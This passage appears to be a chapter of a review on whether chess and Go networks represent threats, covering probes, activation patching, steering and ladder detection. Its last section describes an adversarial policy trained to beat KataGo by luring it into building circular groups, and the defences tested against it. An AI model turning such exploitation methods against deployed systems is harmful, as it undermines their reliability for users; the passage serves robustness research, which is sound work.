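Dead cells show the opposite problem. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the outcome, whichever player fills it, so playing there wastes a move. Probes detected dead cells, though less well than most of the other concepts. But at the end of training, the agent still made useless moves in 25% of the tests for dead cells and for captured cells, a closely related pattern.

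The agent may understand dead cells and still play in them. AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move carries no penalty when the game is already won. In one position where the agent had a certain win, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A person who knew that a cell was dead might also play there if the move didn't affect the result. To test whether an agent uses a concept, we need situations in which ignoring the concept would make the agent more likely to lose.

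### Concepts taken from the search

The probes described so far can find only concepts that the researchers thought of in advance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first. They began with the search, which produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and many others that it rejects. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because of some concept, and that a direction v in the activations corresponds to this concept. They then looked for the vector v with

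the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a rejected line. The concept therefore has to be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step. As in ordinary probes, minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps the vector sparse. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice one also has to rule it out.)

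The researchers also reversed the inequality to find concepts that the chosen line avoids, such as the loss of a piece. This seems a more promising way to find a concept of an opponent's threat. If AlphaZero defends against a fork in the chosen line but allows it in the rejected ones, the vector might correspond to the fork. But the lines also differ in many other ways, including which pieces have moved and how active they are, and the method doesn't identify which difference the vector has captured.

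To reduce this problem, Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several rejected ones and then filtered the resulting vectors. To check whether a vector was teachable, they used it to select example positions, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on the final version's moves in those positions, and tested this student on new examples. Training on these examples helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they could reconstruct those vectors just as well from human games. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors survived, so a direction that separates good lines from bad ones in a particular search is usually not a reusable concept.

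They also tested the method on known concepts. On a collection of puzzles grouped by strategic theme, the vectors ranked the examples correctly in 92% of new comparisons. For the concepts in Stockfish's evaluation, they did so in only 76%. A random direction would be right about half of the time. When the researchers added a theme's vector to the network's activations, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, and the more accurate vectors helped more. This is some evidence that the network uses these directions, though it concerns known strategic themes rather than the new concepts or threats in particular.

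Finally, four grandmasters tried to learn the new concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
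| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth player gained only one puzzle. The student network had a control group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none. They may have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues mention that difficulty could vary between puzzles. The study is decent evidence that people can learn from the positions these vectors select, but weaker evidence that each player learned the particular concept.

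One of the new concepts involves something like threats. In the positions that illustrate it, AlphaZero improves its own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to b3 to force a Black rook to defend a pawn passively, then starts to play on the other side of the board. A commentator would probably say that White uses a threat to gain a positional advantage. The researchers compared the concept's vector with known concepts and found the strongest connections with space and recapturing, which suggests a mixture of ideas with no simple name. We can't tell from this whether the network represents the threat separately from the advantage it brings.

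### What a probe's accuracy is worth

Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the concepts a probe predicts best are the ones that matter most to the network's play. They trained several versions of Stockfish's network, each time removing every position that contained a certain concept from the training data. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and the loss in playing strength measured the concept's importance without relying on probes.

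The network trained without positions in which only one side had a queen lost about 32 Elo points. Removing positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops lowered the rating by about 22 points, while doing the same for pairs of knights lowered it by 10. Yet probes on the normal network were almost equally accurate for bishop pairs and knight pairs. As a check, the researchers included a concept they expected to be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. Removing it made no significant difference, and probes predicted it least well.

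Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in strength was 0.69. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network didn't improve the correlation. Comparing the normal network with the one that had never seen the concept worked better. When the probe was a small neural network, the difference in its accuracy between these two networks had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss in strength. These figures are rough because they come from only six concepts, and none of the six is a threat. Removing positions may also have kept the networks from learning other useful things. Still, the results for bishops and knights clearly show that ranking concepts by how well a probe detects them can mislead.

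*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more pessimistic result. It studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected advanced squares for a knight), were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but typically only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. The paper concludes that the network's later layers move away from human concepts as they get closer to choosing a move.

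Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there. For knight outposts, the best method's accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, and the network's own play also gets much worse in Chess960, which supports their view. But the probes may explain part of the drop, since they could have learned features that accompany an outpost in ordinary positions but not in shuffled ones. The Chess960 data set has only 40 positions for each concept, which makes it hard to train a better probe.

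The decline in later layers is ambiguous in the same way as AlphaZero's threat score. The early layers are close to the raw board, so a probe there may be picking up the placement of the pieces rather than anything the network has computed. In the later layers, the information may be in a form that simple probes can't find. A more flexible probe that combined all the activations in a layer did worse than the simple ones even in the early layers, so its low accuracy in the later layers isn't good evidence that the concepts are gone.

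Human concepts also don't always become harder to detect in deeper layers. Schut and colleagues got 92% accuracy on strategic themes from AlphaZero's layer 19, near the end of the part that its policy and value outputs share. They took their themes from the same puzzle collection that Lomasov and colleagues used for ordinary chess. The two studies measured accuracy differently and examined different networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they are evidence against a general rule that stronger play requires concepts that are less human, as are the mate-threat probes, which became more accurate throughout AlphaZero's network. A concept that bears directly on the next move may be more useful near the output than a general feature of the position.

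The next step is to change a concept and see whether the network's move changes. Changing the board to do this often changes other things too. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its king and can be captured. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the check could explain any difference in the network's output. Changing the network's activations instead leaves the board the same, but it may produce a combination of activations that would never occur in a real game. The network might then play a different move only because its computation has broken down.

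## Whether Leela Chess Zero uses the threats it encodes

Leela Chess Zero is an openly available engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its recent networks are transformers that give each of the 64 squares its own activations, much as a language model does for each word. Researchers can therefore change what the network has computed about, say, h4 and leave the other 63 squares alone. Most of the experiments use the policy network without search, playing its preferred move, and "Leela" below means this network. It still plays well, with a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

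### Changing one square at a time

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela looks ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. They count both players' moves, so the rook move is the third.

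Their main method is activation patching, which replaces some of the network's activations for one position with those from a slightly different position. They first altered each puzzle, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela no longer preferred the winning move. They chose alterations that hardly affected the weaker network, since a simple rule of thumb would then probably not explain the difference between the original and altered puzzles. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered puzzle. If this makes Leela much less likely to choose the winning move, the replaced activations held information that it needed.

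The replacement comes from a position the network has processed normally, so it is less artificial than an arbitrary change, but it may still form an unrealistic combination with the other 63 squares.

The researchers measured the change in log odds. If the winning move has probability p before patching and p′ afterwards, then

effect = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the square where the first move lands had the largest effect. In between, the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) became important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which had an average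 effect of 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

They also used ablation, which sets part of the computation to zero. In Leela's transformer, each attention head passes information between squares, with a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often had a large weight for passing information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This usually had a far larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

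Other heads have weights that follow the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land, which should hide what the rook could do from there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

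Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. Given the landing square t of the first move, the probe scores every square y by

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations of the two squares and training sets U, V and c. The highest score gives the predicted landing square, and a similar formula then gives the square the piece comes from. The first step was right in up to 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

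These experiments are strong evidence that Leela uses information about the move it will play after its next one, which is part of what using a threat requires. However, a board threat is a gain a player could make if the opponent passed, and the third move in these puzzles follows the opponent's best reply. In the knight example, Black can't pass because the sacrifice gives check. A closer test would use a quiet move, such as the rook move to the open e-file. One could patch e8, where White threatens mate, and check whether the rook move becomes less likely.

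The evidence about the opponent's reply is also less clear. Patching the landing square of this second move had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The reply may be too obvious in most of these puzzles for the network to need much information about it, or the first move may look just as good when the opponent's best reply is suppressed. In 83% of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The results were weaker for the remaining puzzles.

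### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. A probe still found the seventh move more often than a probe on a random network did, but its accuracy was low, so Leela's look-ahead seems to reach only about that far.

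Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It matters less when all three moves land on different squares, and hardly at all when the player recaptures on the square where the opponent has just moved. The same differences appear later in the line, for example at moves three to five, so the head seems to respond to a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the line.

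The head L12H12 has a much larger effect when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. Cruz concludes that Leela processes the two kinds of position differently. This is some evidence against a single concept of a threat, which should cover both a threatened mate and a threatened fork. However, the two heads could still pass their information to a shared state in a later layer.

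In three-move puzzles where all the moves land on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Many ordinary threats fit this pattern. For example, White moves a rook to e1, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to make an escape square, and White then plays elsewhere. The known mechanism is therefore clearest for sacrifices and least clear for threats that the opponent parries with a quiet move.

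Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela gave two good first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines. The result also makes it less plausible that Leela simply associates a board pattern with a single move.

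Probes could find the opponent's replies in the activations, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. In Harding's terms, the activations satisfy the information condition, but nobody has yet shown that they satisfy the use condition. Patching one square at a time can miss information spread over many squares, so the network may still use the replies. Cruz also says that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

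### Features for mate threats

These studies looked for moves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for whatever the network computes and then tried to name it. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, and trained a simpler substitute for each of its layers. For the part of a layer that processes each square separately, the substitute is

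z = the K largest entries of (W·x + b), with the rest set to zero
ŷ = D·z + d

where x is the layer's input and ŷ approximates its output. Each entry of z is a feature. There are 16,384 of them for this part of each layer, but only 30 can be active on a square at once, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. A similar method gives as many features again for the attention heads. The substitutes are imperfect and, in the attention layers especially, lose some of what the network computes.

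The researchers looked at the squares where each feature was most active, guessed what it meant and wrote a rule to check the guess. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| The researchers' description | What the rule checks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | Squares where the queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
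| Own queen or rook can give checkmate | Squares where the queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check costs the player a rook or queen | Own rooks and queens behind a king in check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opponent's rook or queen threatens check on a half-open file | Squares it could check from within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way | 98.3% | 39.5% |

The first feature is the best candidate for a representation of a board threat. Very few squares on a typical board are targets of a threatened mate, so a precision of 67% is far better than chance. But the feature is inactive in nine out of ten cases that the rule covers. Lin and colleagues think low recall usually means the network has several narrow features where people have one concept. If so, Leela might detect most mate threats without any state that represents mate threats in general.

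The second feature has much better recall, but its rule tests only whether a check is possible, which is less than its name suggests. It also concerns a move the player could make immediately, so it describes an available win, not a threat.

To see how features affect moves, the researchers examined one position in detail. White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.75%, less than the 35.8% it gave to capturing the knight on g7 with a pawn. That knight blocks Black's rook on f7 from reaching h7, and a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends was active on g7 but not on h7.

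Lin and colleagues copied this feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. Capturing on h7 was still mate because the board hadn't changed, but the probability of that move fell to 9.32%. Several later features on h7 that concern attacks on the king disappeared, and the one for a mate by the player's own queen or rook became 31.5% weaker.

This is good evidence that BT4 uses information about defended squares, and the direction of the change fits what the feature supposedly represents. It also comes close to meeting Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong, because the researchers produced a false "defended" signal and the network's move preferences changed accordingly. But they changed a feature for defence and didn't test whether switching a threat on or off makes the network parry or ignore it. The result would also be more convincing if it were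 compared with the effect of copying unrelated features to h7.

They also tested the bishop's support. Blocking the information that three features passed from d3 to h7 lowered the mating move's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. This larger drop is harder to interpret, because the subtraction does more than remove the information and may push the activations to values they would never normally take.

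The oddest result is that removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but setting the feature that detects it to zero had nearly the same effect, at 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute BT4's failure to favor the mate to too much weight on defensive considerations. This is plausible, but BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so a position where it favors another move is unusual and may not show how it normally works.

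Two shorter cases are closer to real threats. In one, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend the square. In the other, BT4 chooses a queen check that also stops a threatened mate, and one of the features that influence this choice represents mate threats by the opponent's queen. Both cases are what we would expect from an engine that represents a threat and uses it to choose a defence. But Lin and colleagues mostly describe them and don't test them with interventions like the earlier one on h7. All the evidence on how BT4 uses its threat features comes from a few case studies.

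There is related evidence about forks from Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Maia-3 and Leela's transformers belong to a family of designs called Chessformer, and Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that found tactical concepts in a Chessformer network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a forking move changed. From these changes, Litman calculated the average depth of the computation:

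depth = Σ (layer × effect of the heads in that layer) / Σ (effect of the heads in that layer)

When the rating setting rose from 700 to 2,500, the depth at which the network processed knight forks of king and queen increased by about 0.86 layers. Litman then edited the positions so that the same knight move only gave check, or only attacked the queen. Those increases were 0.40 and 0.34 layers, which together are less than the increase for the fork. So the network may process a knight fork as something more than a check plus an attack on the queen. But for pawns, forks and simple checks gave indistinguishable results, which suggests that any such feature is specific to a particular piece. The measure is also indirect, because it shows where in the network the processing happens, not what the activations represent. Even quiet moves shifted to deeper layers as the rating rose.

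### Solved in the middle, lost at the end

The mate on h7 is one of many wins that a Leela network computes but doesn't choose. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and found thousands of puzzles that it solves in its middle layers but not in its output.

A technique called the logit lens shows which move each layer favours. It switches off the contributions of all later layers and sends what remains to the network's normal output stage. Each layer can then be treated as a separate chess player, and these players get stronger with depth. In a tournament between them, the player from layer 10 had an Elo rating of 1,082, the one from the penultimate layer had 1,670, and the full network had 2,268.

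In a forgotten puzzle, the winning move is the top choice in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of them, using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required that Leela, after the first move was played for it, gave each of its later moves in the solution a probability above 50%. Leela could therefore continue the winning line in every one of these puzzles, even though it didn't choose the first move.

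About 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and 77% begin with a check. Nearly half of the winning lines end in mate, and about half of those are mates in two. In 68% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

Because there are so many layers, some might favour the right move by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had the same kind of effect as before, but somewhat smaller. The probe found the third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. In one mate-in-two puzzle, setting the single important weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

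They also checked how often a middle layer's solution depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the penultimate layer still favoured the winning move. Setting that one weight to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero did so in 9.8%. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Both of those percentages are probably underestimates, because the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes. Luck or simple rules may still explain some forgotten puzzles, but clearly not all.

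In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, and the final processing of each square then replaces it with another move.

Leela's training would have rewarded the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles if these positions had come up. Leela learned to copy a search's visit counts, so training could explain its quiet moves if that search also missed the sacrifices. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the penultimate layer was closer to the search's visit counts than the final output was.

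The researchers suggest that Leela's last layers contain a general preference for safe play, which helps in ordinary games but is wrong in the puzzles Leela fails. In over 90% of the puzzles it solves, the final output is closer to the training target than the penultimate layer's output is, which supports this explanation.

### What the steering direction stands for

To test the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues tried to weaken the preference for safety. They used the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8, including its threat score. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes a score c, and then took the average over the network's move probabilities π(m):

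Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Suppose a quiet move improves the player's score for the opponent's threats by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and a sacrifice worsens it by 30. If a policy plays the quiet move 80% of the time and the sacrifice 20% of the time, its Δc, the average change in that score, is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = +10. If it plays the quiet move only 40% of the time, Δc is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10. In Leela, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats and protecting the player's own king.

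The researchers then calculated which small change to the activations would raise Δc fastest, and averaged this direction over 10,000 positions from computer games. The steering formula is

h′ = h + α · (average size of h) · v

where h stands for the activations of a square, v is the averaged direction with length 1, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes the network care less about the opponent's threats. The same change applies to all 64 squares.

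The best setting steered the penultimate layer with α = −0.5. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering of this kind raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4% on puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. Over the full set, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

Random directions had much less effect. Steering towards the player's own threats, or towards attacks on the opponent's king, also worked well. The direction may work partly by favouring checks, captures and sacrifices, whatever their effect on threats. Scores that separate these kinds of move more cleanly tended to steer better, but this explained only part of the differences between scores. The score for the opponent's threats exceeded the effect predicted from this trend by more than any other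 score.

This is decent evidence that a preference for safe moves causes many of the failures, but much weaker evidence that Leela has an internal concept of an opponent's threat. Sandmann and colleagues calculated threat scores with Stockfish, outside the network, and looked for activations that shift Leela's choice towards moves with certain results, so the direction is defined by consequences. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, they didn't probe the activations for threat scores.

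One could calculate such a direction for almost any network and any score. Suppose a network had no information about threats but tended to avoid sacrifices. Sacrifices often leave pieces open to attack, so weakening this tendency would change the average threat score. The calculation would find the tendency, and we could easily mistake it for sensitivity to threats. Stockfish's score is also only a rough measure of threats.

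Researchers could combine the two methods by training a probe on Leela to detect whether the opponent threatens mate, then steering the network while monitoring the probe. If the probe still detects the threat and Leela sacrifices anyway, steering has probably changed how much weight the network gives to the threat. If the probe stops detecting it, steering may have made that information unavailable to the rest of the network. Both changes could produce the same move, so the move alone wouldn't distinguish them. Sandmann and colleagues also treat the Stockfish terms only as stand-ins for whatever Leela represents.

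### Plans that the network computes but doesn't play

Forgotten puzzles show that a representation can affect Leela's output without determining its move. In the mate in two above, look-ahead raises the winning move's probability from 1.0% to 5.8%, which is enough to pass a test based on ablation, but Leela still plays a different move. Someone who decoded the mating line from the middle layers and predicted that Leela would play it would be wrong, even though the network had computed the line.

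An observer who treated every attacking line in the activations as a plan would raise many false alarms. Even in puzzles that Leela solves, the penultimate layer ranks a different move first 23% of the time. To predict the next move, the observer also needs to know how strongly the last layers weight that line against the alternatives, because in chess most of these solutions disappear in those layers.

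The network may still represent an attack that is missing from its output. A modest change to one layer recovers most of the forgotten solutions, and so does ordinary search, without access to the activations. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles at different search budgets, with both Leela's normal policy and the policy from its penultimate layer.

| Positions searched | Solved with the normal policy | Solved with the penultimate layer's policy |
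|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search succeeds because the network evaluates these positions much better one move later. Its average estimate of the player's chance of winning is 21.6% before the winning move and 75.6% after it. The engine plays none of the sacrifices after a single evaluation, but nearly all of them after about two thousand. A search-based agent can therefore play a line that its network computes and rejects, and how often it does so depends on how long it searches.

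## How well Go programs grasp atari, ladders and living groups

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela computes a winning line and then gives it too little weight. In the best-known failures of Go programs, the network instead misjudges the position itself, and search often doesn't correct the error. Go is therefore useful for testing two of the conditions for representing a concept, that the representation can be wrong and that it carries over to new situations.

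Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### Atari, sente and ko threats

A move gives atari if it leaves an enemy group with only one liberty, so that the player can capture the group next turn. A program can check this by counting. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it nearby, because ignoring it would cost too much. This depends on the whole board. If V is again the value of a position to the player making the move m, then m is sente when

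V(m, then the opponent's best reply elsewhere) > V(m, then the opponent's best local reply)

Suppose Black gives atari to two white stones, and saving them is worth 6 points to White. If White's best move elsewhere is worth 15 points, White lets the stones die, so the atari isn't sente. If saving the stones is worth 25 points instead, White has to answer, and Black then gets the 15-point move. Black threatens to capture in both cases.

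The pass-based size of a threat, T, doesn't distinguish these cases. T compares a pass with the best reply anywhere on the board, so in the first case it would be about 15 only because passing gives up the big move elsewhere.

Ko threats show even more clearly that the value of a threat is relative. A ko is a shape in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so a player who has just lost a stone must play elsewhere before retaking the ko. A ko threat is a move elsewhere that the opponent will want to answer. Once the opponent answers, the position has changed and the player can retake the ko. The opponent will ignore the threat if winning the ko is worth more than answering it, so an atari that works as a threat in a small ko can fail in a big one.

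A ko threat is closer to what Schelling called a warning than to coercion, because a player whose ko threat goes unanswered is glad to carry it out. It does look a little like coercion, since players make ko threats to get the opponent to reply.

### Probes for the words of human reviewers

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used human commentary to label positions. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position used the term. They probed both ELF OpenGo, which was trained by reinforcement learning much as AlphaGo Zero was, and a network trained to imitate human moves.

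Each score below is the chance that a probe gives a higher rank to a random position whose comment uses the term than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
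| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Require an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were clearly easier to predict than 60 control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from the same network with random weights. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari". Tomlin and colleagues think such words tend to accompany particular Go situations.

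Comments are noisy labels for what is on the board. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because both players have seen it, and they sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game. The atari probe therefore predicts whether a reviewer mentions atari, which may depend as much on its importance as on the number of liberties. "Force" is the term in the table closest to sente, but it also has everyday meanings, so its low score is weak evidence about whether the networks represent forcing moves.

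Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. Probes predicted these patterns much better, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98, and worked best on the early layers. The reviewers' terms were easiest to predict from the later layers, which the researchers take as a sign that those layers encode more abstract ideas. They don't claim that either network uses this information to choose moves.

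### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

A ladder is a series of ataris. The defender escapes each one by adding a stone, but this gives the group only two liberties, and the attacker then takes one away. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. If the defender already has a stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, the group can connect to it and escape. Whether the first atari is a good move can therefore depend on a single stone on the other side of the board.

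Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero, a Go program closely modelled on AlphaGo Zero, takes ladder breakers into account. Du used the program's policy network without search. Du built 50 pairs of ladder positions, with a breaker in one position of each pair, and measured the average log probability of the move that continues the ladder. It was −0.925 without a breaker, equivalent to a probability of 39.7%, and −3.375 with one, or 3.4%.

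Du then used activation patching, copying activations from the boards with a breaker to the matching boards without one. The effect of a replacement is

effect = (log probability after patching − log probability without breaker) / (log probability with breaker − log probability without breaker)

An effect of 100% means that the network treats the clear ladder exactly as if it were blocked.

Each of Leela Zero's 40 blocks has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. This corresponds to the ladder move's probability falling from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although nothing on the board blocks the ladder. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%.

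This is strong evidence that Leela Zero uses the channel. It also nearly meets the condition about error, because a false "blocked" signal made the network avoid a ladder that works.

The channel also responds about as early as it can. Information can travel only two points per block in each direction, so in one of Du's examples the breaker needs at least four blocks to affect the ladder move. The channel's activations for the two boards differ sharply by then.

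Channel 118 doesn't represent ladders, however. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so there was no longer a ladder, the network's move preferences changed completely, but the channel stayed almost the same. The channel seems to indicate that something stands in a certain diagonal path, and other parts of the network have to determine whether that matters.

Its generality is limited in other ways too. The network appears to have a separate breaker channel for each of the four directions a ladder can run, whereas a person who understands one ladder can turn the board to understand the others. Leela Zero was also much worse at judging ladders that had already run for more or fewer moves than those in Du's examples. Du attributes the trouble with long ladders to their rarity in training, since good players foresee how they will end and seldom play them out.

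Ladders are difficult partly because the relevant stones are so far apart. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on a million human games. One had only convolutional blocks, which combine information from neighbouring points, while the other also had transformer blocks, which can relate any two points directly. They then trained a probe on each network to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder. The probe was right 59.15% of the time on the convolutional network and 80.01% on the mixed one. Half of the ladders worked, but uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so 59.15% may be further above chance than it looks. This task is harder than the one in Tomlin and colleagues' study, where the probe only had to detect that a ladder was on the board.

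### The attack on KataGo's circular groups

A living group is one that the opponent can't capture, even by moving first. A group is certain to live if it has two separate eyes, which are empty spaces it surrounds. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone in either eye would have no liberties.

KataGo is the strongest openly available Go program, and with a little search it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

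An earlier version of the adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon. After the researchers prevented this, a new adversary found a weakness that has more to do with Go itself. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring.

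The adversary loses to amateurs, but one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, including one win after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, humans usually need the head start. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start.

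KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with circular groups. The original attack soon stopped working, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tested two other defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch to about the level of top human players. The table shows how often circular attacks won. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

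| Defending network | Simulations per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, without a defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Same network | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
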